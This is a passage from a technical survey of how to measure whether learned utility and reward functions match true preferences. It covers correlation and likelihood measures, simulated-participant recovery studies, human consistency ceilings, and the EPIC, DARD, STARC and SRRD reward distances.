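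The reversed list has the higher Pearson correlation because the holiday is so far from the other prizes that it dominates the sums. Which function is better depends on the decisions Ana will face. The list of test outcomes matters just as much, because if the raffle had no holiday, the values 0, 1 and 2 would be perfect on every measure and we would not detect the error in the fourth value. Measures such as EPIC and STARC, which compare reward functions for sequential tasks, are meant to tie the degree of agreement to a limit on regret.

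Reporting several measures together helps because one can reveal errors that another misses. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) compares preference weights estimated from people with weights estimated from AI systems that imitate them. It reports the Pearson correlation, the root mean squared error, the share of weights with the same sign, and the share of AI weights that fall within the human 95% confidence intervals. It computes the error without first rescaling the weights to match, which is sensible when both sets are in the same units. If a method halved every weight, the correlation would still be 1 and the signs would still match, so only the error without rescaling and the confidence intervals could reveal the problem.

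### Predicting held-out choices

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which v(winner) > v(loser). If the test contains every pair once and Ana makes no mistakes, accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's correlation, so it too doesn't measure whether the sizes of the utility differences are right.

Held-out likelihood also depends on how confident each prediction was. Researchers usually report it as the average of the loss that trains reward models,

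−(1/N) · Σ ln σ(v(winner) − v(loser)),

over N comparisons, where a lower number is better and a coin toss scores 0.693. Suppose Ana chooses between pairs of raffle prizes according to the Bradley-Terry model, and all six pairs are equally common. Her true utilities predict 89% of her choices, and so do the recovered ones. But the true utilities have an average loss of 0.256 and the recovered ones 0.337, because they give the voucher a 27% chance of beating the holiday, which almost never happens.

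The likelihood is much less sensitive to an error in the other direction. If the fit put the holiday at 20 instead of 10, the loss would rise by less than 0.001. The only evidence against 20 is Ana choosing another prize over the holiday, which happens about once in 12,000 comparisons. Yet under this function, she would give up the voucher for a gamble that gives her a 15% chance of the holiday and the mug otherwise. The true utility of that gamble is 1.5.

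### Predicting comparisons and recovering weights

When utility is a weighted sum of features, researchers can compare the weights instead of the utilities. The cosine similarity of true weights w and recovered weights z is

Σ w(k)·z(k) / √(Σ w(k)² · Σ z(k)²).

Cosine similarity is unaffected by the overall scale of the weights, but it depends on the units of the features. In an earlier example, Ana's utility was 1 for each hour of live music and 0.5 for each friend present. A recovered function with weights of 0 on music and 0.5 on friends has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with hers. If we measure music in minutes, her weight on it becomes 1/60 and the similarity rises to 0.999, although neither function has changed. The similarity means little unless the features are on a sensible common scale, for example with each measured in units of its typical variation.

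Good prediction doesn't guarantee good weights either. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, work out when each is possible. They assume that the weights are never negative and add up to 1, and they define two errors:

- e₁ is the probability that the recovered and true functions disagree about which option in a random pair is better.
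- e₂ is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, Σ (z(k) − w(k))².

If people never make mistakes, the number of comparisons needed to get e₁ below ε with probability at least 1 − δ is roughly proportional to (m + ln(1/δ))/ε, where m is the number of features. This holds for any distribution of pairs, provided that the test pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs.

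There is no such guarantee for e₂, even with perfect answers. Suppose one evening in every pair has both more music and more friends than the other. Ana always picks that evening, whatever her weights. A function that counts only music and one that counts only friends both predict all her answers, though their weights are as far apart as any two sets of weights can be. The error in the weights becomes visible only when she has to choose between more music and more friends.

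Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes can help recover the weights, as they did with the sizes of utility gaps. The distance between estimated and true weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n comparisons, as long as the pairs vary in every combination of features. Mistakes make e₁ harder to reduce, though, because Ge and colleagues score predictions against Ana's true preference, not her noisy answer. If the options in almost every pair are nearly tied, each answer is nearly random, and in the worst case the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially as ε shrinks.

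Recovering the weights is much easier when we can choose the questions. Ana's weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 2/3 for an hour of music and 1/3 for a friend. If we ask whether she would rather have an extra hour or an extra friend, she picks the hour, so the weight on music must be above 1/2. If we then offer her one extra hour or three extra friends, she picks the friends, so the weight on music must be below 3/4. Each answer halves the remaining range, and ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth. With more features, the method repeats this search for each one, and the total number of questions grows in proportion to m · ln(√m/ε).

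If Ana makes mistakes, we can ask each question many times and take her majority answer. The number of repetitions needed rises quickly as the search narrows, because the questions approach exact ties. Under Bradley-Terry noise, halving the target error takes about four times as many repetitions. The method also requires a real option for every combination of features we ask about, but we can't offer someone two chatbot answers that differ only in politeness.

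### Simulated people with known utilities

The direct way to test recovery is to plant utilities in simulated people, fit their choices, and compare what comes back.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) measures recovery for the Utility Bayesian Model, which describes how people learn what others value. In the paper's game, one player chooses between two splits of points, such as 5 for me and 1 for you, or 3 each. The researchers built 526 candidate utility functions by switching 17 features on and off. The function that best fitted data from 73 real players has seven parameters: a weight on one's own payoff, a weight on the other player's payoff, a penalty for having less than the other player (envy), a penalty for having more (guilt), and three exponents that make the terms nonlinear.

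One simulation tested whether the procedure could find the right function among the 526. Stanley and colleagues created 73 artificial players who used the winning function with parameters from the human fits, and had them play up to 150 random games. They fitted every candidate to the results and ranked them by

BIC = k · ln(n) + 2 × (negative log-likelihood),

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. Lower is better, so an extra parameter has to earn its place by improving the fit. The true function came first whenever each player had more than 76 games. The paper also mentions a threshold of 16, which is not among the sample sizes it lists. The real players gave about 120 responses each, so either threshold is low enough.

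Recovering the parameters was much harder. In a separate simulation, 73 artificial players each made 60 choices with randomly drawn parameters. The average correlation between true and recovered parameters was 0.97 for the best one-parameter function and 0.44 for the best nine-parameter one. For the winning function it was 0.63, with large differences between parameters:

| Parameter | Correlation between true and recovered values |
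|---|---|
| Weight on the other player's payoff | 0.86 |
| Weight on own payoff | 0.83 |
| Envy | 0.71 |
| Exponent on the other player's payoff | 0.67 |
| Guilt | 0.60 |
| Exponent on own payoff | 0.39 |
| Exponent on envy and guilt | 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the recovered exponents account for only about 15% of the variation in the true ones. A researcher could therefore correctly identify which function people use and still know little about how exponents differ between players. This can happen because the ranking of functions pools all 73 players, while each player's parameters must be estimated from that player's choices alone, and quite different combinations of parameters can predict nearly the same choices.

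Group averages were more reliable. Stanley and colleagues treated the parameters fitted to the real players as the truth, simulated new choices from them and fitted the model again to those choices. The new average exponent on the other player's payoff was almost exactly right. The average exponent on one's own payoff was too high by 0.31 standard deviations and the one on envy and guilt was too low by 0.37, errors that a correlation alone would not have shown.

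Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, assigned known preference vectors to simulated participants. In their method, a language model proposes ten dimensions on which options differ, such as moral integrity for dilemmas or emotional depth for films, and the fit estimates how much a person cares about each. Each condition had 50 simulated participants. Each participant cared about two or three dimensions, with positive or negative weights of magnitude 1.5 to 3, and made 20 choices with Bradley-Terry noise.

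The fitted weights predicted 58.7% of held-out choices between moral dilemmas, compared with 52.2% for a fit that used ten random dimensions. For films, the figures were 64.7% and 55.1%. These accuracies are modest for a simulation in which the choice model is exactly right, and they show that 20 noisy choices provide little information about ten weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues knew the true vectors, but they reported accuracy and likelihood and gave no measure of how close the fitted vectors came to them. Ge and colleagues' argument implies that accuracy and likelihood aren't enough to establish how close the vectors were.

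### When the simulation shares the fitter's assumptions

Wojtowicz and colleagues state that their simulated participants follow the choice model that their fitting procedure assumes. Most recovery studies do the same, so a successful recovery shows only that the procedure works on people who behave as it assumes. Failure means that there are too few data or that the procedure is faulty, and recovery is unlikely to be easier with real people.

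*From Weights to Words* ran the same experiment on simulated participants and 899 real people, so we can compare simulated results with real ones unusually directly. Some of the real people also responded to the model's guesses about what they cared about, either by keeping or removing each guess or by choosing a level from a five-point list. The table shows the gain in held-out accuracy, in percentage points, with identical settings for simulated and real participants.

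| Source of the gain | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: proposed instead of random dimensions | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Dilemmas: keeping or removing guesses | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Dilemmas: choosing levels | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Films: proposed instead of random dimensions | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Films: keeping or removing guesses | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Films: choosing levels | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The simulation predicted the direction of all six gains correctly but overstated five of them, and three of the real gains from feedback are too small to distinguish from zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that real people systematically over-report or under-report some dimensions, and that the simulation may have used poor settings. Poor settings can't explain the overstatement, because real people gained even less with those settings than with better-tuned ones (1.1 points instead of 2.3 for choosing levels on dilemmas).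 With 50 simulated participants per condition, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The study by Stanley and colleagues has a similar gap. In its main test of function recovery, all the artificial players used the winning function. But when they allowed each real player to be described by either of two functions, 37 of the 73 fitted the second one better. That function treats payoffs as gains and losses around the middle value of 3, which is a different account of how people judge the same choices. The simulation shows that the procedure can identify a function that all players share, but the real players may not have shared one.

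Researchers can also make simulated users deliberately violate the assumed choice model. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) gives its simulated users a 10% chance of a wrong answer however far apart the options are, and lets them report indifference with a probability that falls as the gap grows. Their weights range from 0.01 to 100, so cosine similarity would mostly reflect the largest one or two. The paper reports relative regret instead.

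In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulate people torn between priorities, such as saving the most lives and saving a relative. When forced to choose, these people answer at random, follow a bias, or let one priority settle the matter. The fitted model doesn't account for any of these behaviors. The resulting loss of accuracy was large on some measures and modest on others, so reporting only one measure could have made the problem look serious or trivial.

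Someone may want a rule for allocating kidneys to avoid burdening one group more than others. What this priority implies for one pair of patients depends on how the rule treats all the other patients. Flanigan and Si show that the strongest priorities of this type cannot be detected from answers to single comparisons, so a function could predict every held-out answer and miss them entirely.

### Ceilings for real people

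With real people, the true utility function is unknown, so accuracy has to be judged against something else. An accuracy of 70% is poor if a person always gives the same answer to the same question, but impressive if their answers are nearly random. Researchers commonly measure how often people repeat their answer when asked the same question again, and treat that rate as the maximum achievable accuracy.

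Agreement on a repeated question is actually a little lower than the best possible accuracy, because both answers contain noise. If Ana compared every pair of raffle prizes twice, her answers would match 83% of the time, while her true utilities predict 89% of them. In general, if the two answers are independent and match with frequency A, the best possible accuracy lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

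It equals A only if every question is either completely clear or a 50/50 choice. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, A is too high and the range no longer holds.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured participants' self-consistency in an experiment where 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models at once. After each set of conversations, participants ranked the models and rated each one from 0 to 100. The ranking implied by the ratings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.57 with the explicit ranking, which, without ties, corresponds to agreement on about 78% of pairs. The same model came first in both rankings 68.8% of the time.

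This is a looser ceiling than a true repeat would give. People gave both judgments in the same sitting, which probably made them more consistent than they would be a month later. But they answered in two formats, and small differences in how people use a rating scale would make them look less consistent. Even so, people who had just finished the conversations named two different favourites in almost a third of cases.

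Kirk and colleagues used the ceiling to help judge whether GPT-4o, a language model, could stand in for the participants. They gave it each participant's profile and had it rank the four models in 1,855 matching trials. The table compares its rankings with the participants'.

| Source of the ranking | Kendall correlation | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
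| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% |

The simulated rankings matched the human ones much better when averaged over everyone. Kirk and colleagues fitted one score per model to the human rankings and one to the simulated rankings. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99 for one version of the simulation and 0.98 for the other, partly because errors about individuals can cancel out. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model shown first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the one shown last in only 7.2%. Because the order was random, this bias favoured no model overall. A correlation across four scores is also a weak test. The version with a correlation of 0.99 put the wrong model first, while the version with 0.98 had all four in the right order.

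Other projects use agreement between different people as the ceiling. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper takes this as a practical upper bound, and concludes from its model's accuracy of 65.7% that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But if we treat the experts as random draws from one pool, the formula for repeated answers applies here, and the best possible accuracy in predicting a single expert lies between 71.4% and 82.7%. From the agreement rate alone, we can conclude only that the model is between about 6 and 17 points below the ceiling.

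The ceiling on accuracy set by agreement between people differs in meaning from the one set by a single person's self-consistency. If two experts disagree because they want different things from a report, a function that accounted for each expert's preferences could predict both correctly. The accuracy of a function fitted to one person is limited only by how consistent that person's own judgments are.

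The ceiling also depends on the kind of evidence. In PRISM-X, ratings and hypothetical bids for a subscription gave the same best model 72.3% of the time. Stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time. A function that predicts ratings as well as possible may therefore predict behaviour poorly.

Some researchers estimate the true weights from the data and measure recovery against that estimate. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and treats the average of the 98 sets of weights as the target. At nearly every sample size, a method that also uses response times came closer to this target, by cosine similarity, than a Bradley-Terry model fitted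 to the pooled choices. This is good evidence that the method reduces the distortion from pooling people, but weaker evidence that the weights are right, because the target comes from the same choices and relies on the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about people's mistakes.

Asking people whether the result looks right cannot replace testing its predictions, because people may prefer a result that predicts no better. In the film study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, letting participants keep or remove the model's guesses did not improve accuracy on held-out data, even with better-tuned settings. Participants still clearly preferred the summaries of their taste that included their corrections.

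## Distances between reward functions that bound regret

Correlation and squared error can fail badly for sequential tasks, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In the park example, Ana's true rewards for staying at home, walking to the park, staying in the park and walking home are 0, −1, 1 and 0. Potential shaping, which adds amounts that later cancel, turned these into 0, 8, 0 and −10. This didn't change how any two policies compare, but the Pearson correlation between the two lists is −0.44.

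Plain error, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, does no better. The shaped rewards are 13.5 away from the true ones. Multiplying the true rewards by −0.01 gives 0, 0.01, −0.01 and 0, which reverses the ranking of every pair of policies but is only 1.4 away. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this problem is general. Multiplying a reward function by a large constant can make the error as large as we like without changing the ranking of policies, and any reward function is close to its opposite when both are small enough.

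Another option is to train a policy on the recovered reward and score its behaviour with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and explain how it can mislead. A good reward function can fail the test because the training algorithm never found a good policy for it, and a bad one can pass because the test environment doesn't expose its errors. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. A robot trained on that reward will go to A, but if A later becomes unreachable it will go to C, the worst of the three. Training a policy for every candidate reward is also slow, and trying out unproven policies can be dangerous in driving or medicine.

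### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues compare the reward functions directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step rewrites each function in a standard form that is identical for all functions that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state, while S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. The three added terms use the average reward for leaving s′, the average for leaving s, and the average over all moves. If shaping lowers the reward of every move out of s by Φ(s), it also lowers the average for leaving s by Φ(s), so subtracting that average undoes the change. The term for s′ similarly cancels what shaping adds on arrival at s′, and the last term removes any remaining constant.

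Suppose that Ana's rewards depend only on where she starts and ends each turn, and that we draw home and the park equally often. Her true rewards average −0.5 over turns that start at home, 0.5 over turns that start at the park, and 0 over all turns. The reward for staying at home then becomes 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.05. The shaped rewards average 4, −5 and −0.5 over the same sets of turns, and the reward for staying at home becomes 0 + 3.6 − 4 + 0.45, which is again 0.05.

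| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Walk to the park | −1 | 8 | −0.05 |
| Stay in the park | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Walk home | 0 | −10 | −0.95 |

The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two standard forms,

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is their Pearson correlation. The distance is 0 for functions that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A recovered function that missed Ana's dislike of the walk, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0, would be 0.18 from the truth.

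EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that don't show up in a single environment. Gleave and colleagues give two reward functions for a small grid that have the same best policy if every move succeeds, so the rollout method could treat them as equivalent. If the ground is slippery, under one of them it is worth taking a small penalty to keep away from a heavily penalized "cliff". The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

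The distance also limits regret. If R is the true reward function and R̂ the recovered one, the best policy for R̂ has a regret of at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D(R, R̂) / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true rewards. K depends on the coverage distribution, which is the mix of transitions over which we calculate the correlation. It is the largest factor by which the best policy for either function makes some transition more often, at some moment, than the mix contains it. The bound applies even in environments the robot has never seen, provided that the mix includes the transitions that happen there.

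The bound can be very loose. In Ana's case, K is 4 if the four moves are equally common in the mix, because the best policy eventually stays in the park every turn. A distance of 0.18 gives a bound of about 80, although the best and worst plans from home differ by only about 13. The actual regret is zero, since the best policy under the recovered function still goes to the park and stays there. The distance would have to be below 0.03 for the bound to rule out even the worst plan.

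### Choosing the transitions to compare

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions with four methods, using data generated from the true reward, and calculated each function's distance from the true reward under three distributions of transitions. They then trained policies on the rewards in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also designed a reward function, Mirage, to make the test fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

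| Reward function | Distance: random moves | Distance: expert's moves | Distance: both | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
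| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The four learned functions rank in the same order under every mix, and a small distance went with a good return in both mazes. A narrow mix can make a bad reward function look good, as happens with Mirage. An expert heading for the goal almost never passes the remote spot, so the distance calculated from the expert's moves is nearly zero, yet a policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. The problem shows up under the combined mix because the expert's moves get past the wall and the random ones stray from the goal.

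Any test that evaluates a reward function only at sampled points, including the rollout method, has this weakness. Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling from all plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones, which waste samples and loosen the bound.

### DARD: avoid impossible transitions

We can't fully follow that advice with EPIC, because its standard form draws S and S′ independently and so depends on the reward for moving from any state to any other, whatever mix of transitions we use for the correlation. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function's training data contains no such event, so the reward it assigns there is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages these arbitrary rewards into the standard form of ordinary moves.

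Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of where actions lead:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Now S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. The last term pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′, so it can still include impossible moves, but those two states are usually close together. The Pearson distance is then computed as before.

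Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in a game where an agent avoids bouncing balls and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. For each learned reward, the table gives its distances from the true reward, computed on transitions from random actions, and the true return of a policy trained on it.

| Task and learned reward | EPIC | DARD | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, fitted to reward labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
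| Balls, fitted to comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, fitted to reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In the ball game, EPIC put the function fitted to labels almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated function, although policies trained on the fitted function did better than those trained on the true reward (9.6). Impossible transitions caused the large EPIC distance, which fell to 0.014 when Wulfe and colleagues included such transitions in the training data. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the two functions in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 give little indication that the returns were as different as 82 and 33.

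DARD assumes that the environment will work much as it does now, whereas EPIC allows for any change. DARD also performs poorly when all moves from a state have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that acts many times a second, because the comparison then mostly picks up noise. Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD can give a positive distance to two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions. Their example has three states that follow one another in a cycle regardless of the action.

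### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not redistribution, so they can put a distance between functions that rank all policies alike, such as −16 or 0 for passing the nursery (depending on whether the baby wakes) and −8 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) that treats such functions as identical. Each member of the family works in the same way:

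- **Canonicalise.** A linear function c gives the same result for two reward functions exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution. One choice is c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where S′ is the random next state and V(s) is the expected total reward from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random.
- **Normalise.** Dividing c(R) by its size removes differences of scale. A function that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
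- **Measure.** The distance is the ordinary distance between the two results, or any measure that stays within constant factors of it.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, rank all policies in the same order. Larger distances are interpreted using the expected total reward of a policy π, written J₁(π) under R₁ and J₂(π) under R₂. The range of J₁ is the difference between its values for the best and worst policies under R₁.

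A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (range of J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

If R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the recovered one, this bound limits the loss in R₁ from switching to any policy that scores at least as high under R₂ as the current one. It also applies to partly trained policies, whereas the original EPIC bound covers only optimal ones.

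A distance is complete if there is also a constant L > 0 such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (range of J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A large distance then guarantees that some apparent improvement is a serious loss. The definition also requires the distance between two functions to be zero if each makes all policies equally good.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and geometry helps explain why. We can describe a policy by how often it makes each transition, counting later transitions for less. Its total reward is the sum of each transition's frequency times its reward, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies, and better policies lie further along it. If two reward functions have nearly the same direction, moving along one also moves us along the other.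 The wider the angle between them, the more we can lose under one while gaining under the other, and STARC distances grow with this angle.

Any two distances that are sound and complete must agree up to constant factors. Let W be the largest possible loss as a share of the range. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then L₁ · d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂ · d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the distances gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect to improve much on STARC. That seems right for the form of the guarantee, but the constants can be large, so equivalent distances may still differ a lot in practice.

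### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC's regret bound scales with the size of the rewards, but soundness requires a bound that scales with the range of J₁. Rewards can be large even when the choice of policy barely changes the expected return. Suppose the true reward for rolling past the nursery is −1,001 if the baby wakes and +999 if it sleeps, and the garden route is worth 0. If both outcomes are equally likely, the nursery route averages −1, so the robot should take the garden route. A recovered function with rewards of −999 and +1,001 averages +1 and sends the robot past the nursery. The two functions are almost perfectly correlated, so their EPIC distance is only about 0.001.

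EPIC isn't complete either, because it gives a positive distance between a reward that is −16 or 0 and one that is −8 in both cases. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that their distance gives no lower bound on regret, and explain that no distance could give one in every environment. If the next state were random whatever the robot did, all policies would be equally good and no error in the reward would cause any regret. STARC avoids this objection by using the transition probabilities of one particular environment.

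This makes STARC a poor guide to a different environment. The function that fitted Ana's old behaviour but failed once she laid the carpet (−43 if the baby wakes and +27 if it sleeps) has a STARC distance of zero from the true one in the old environment. EPIC gives a positive distance even before the carpet is laid. To see the difference with STARC, we would have to recalculate it with the new probabilities, which is easy but possible only if we know where the robot will be used.

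### How closely the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each pair, they found the best policy for each function, calculated how much return it lost under the other function as a share of the range of achievable returns, and averaged the two losses. They then correlated this regret with each measure. With Euclidean distance used for both normalising and measuring, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Their table also gives results for weighting each transition by its probability in both steps.

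| Standard form | Correlation with regret, unweighted | Correlation with regret, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.856 |

Weighting removes more than half of EPIC's disadvantage, so much of STARC's lead comes from ignoring transitions that rarely or never happen. The test probably also favours STARC because Skalse and colleagues drew a separate random reward for every possible next state. This makes redistribution matter more than it would in a task where rewards depend mainly on the action.

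The correlation also depends on how size and distance are measured. The STARC distances are all equivalent in theory, but their correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, so the theorem gives little help in choosing among them. With an unsuitable combination of measures, the correlation for EPIC's standard form fell to 0.052.

In larger environments, we have to estimate the distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for Reacher, where unrelated reward functions should be about 1.41 apart and opposite ones 2 apart.

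| Function compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Opposite of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the first should be 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this error to noise, which raises an estimate that sums absolute differences. The last estimate is too low, however, so the noise seems to pull all the estimates towards the value for unrelated reward functions. A researcher could use these estimates to choose the best of several reward functions, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough.

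### When most transitions are missing

A robot that can move only to neighbouring squares on a 10-by-10 grid makes fewer than 400 different transitions, while EPIC's standard form uses rewards for at least 10,000. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that missing transitions can keep EPIC from removing shaping properly. The usual estimate adds up the rewards in the sample but divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing.

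One test applied random shaping 1,000 times to the same constant reward in a world with eight states, and each time calculated EPIC's standard form for one transition. When the sample included every transition, the result was always the same. When a third of the transitions were missing, the result had a standard deviation of 2.84, and when 77% were missing, 7.36, compared with an underlying reward of 1.

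Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses a longer standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s, respectively. S₃ contains all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. Each potential now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so shaping cancels even if s and s′ lead to very different states. Most of the terms also involve only moves that follow one another naturally, which a sample is likely to contain.

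Nyanhongo and colleagues compare how much shaping can remain in the worst case, relative to the largest possible value of the standard form. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the upper bound is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes the sample contains nearly all the natural moves. SRRD's smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error on every dataset.

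Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward function and a shaped copy of it in two 20-by-20 environments, so the correct distance was always 0. SRRD needed fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC to approach 0. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did barely better than a Pearson distance computed without converting the rewards to a standard form.

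They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of recorded behaviour, by finding the most similar reward functions from known agents. Across seven domains and four sources of rewards, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24. Many of the gaps were only a few percentage points, but for game scores in StarCraft II the accuracies were 76.5% for SRRD, 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. Telling agents apart is a different task from predicting regret, so these results are indirect evidence that SRRD is a good measure of recovery.

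Neither experiment includes STARC. Nyanhongo and colleagues left it out because estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. That objection is fair for comparing many functions in a large environment, but estimating V takes little computation in a small one.

### The need for a true reward

These distances measure recovery only if one of the two functions is the true reward or a trustworthy substitute. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain the true rewards, and researchers use them this way. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a new training method reduced the EPIC distance between image-scoring reward models and the known reward in every environment tested. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*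 (2026) computes the Pearson distance without first converting the rewards to a standard form. This is reasonable when both functions score only the current state, because shaping would make the reward depend on the next state too.

For real preferences, Gleave and colleagues suggest building one good approximation from a large human dataset and comparing it with reward functions learned with fewer resources. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the approximation is within ε of the true reward, a function's distance from the true reward is at most ε plus its distance from the approximation. However, we usually can't tell how large ε is without access to the true reward. They also suggest looking for clusters of similar reward functions learned by different methods, since agreement makes an error less likely. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the methods assume the same wrong choice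 model.

Language model researchers often treat a second reward model as the true reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) puts the scores of its trained reward models and a "gold" reward model on a common scale, then compares their distributions over 2,000 unseen instructions. It compares whole distributions because an average hides differences among the highest scores, which have the largest effect on training. But two reward models can have identical score distributions and still rank responses differently.

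Even a hand-written reward can be a poor substitute for the intended behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines 67 learned policies for simulated humanoid robots that are supposed to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the task's built-in reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar amounts. A recovered function at distance zero from that reward would have had the same flaws.

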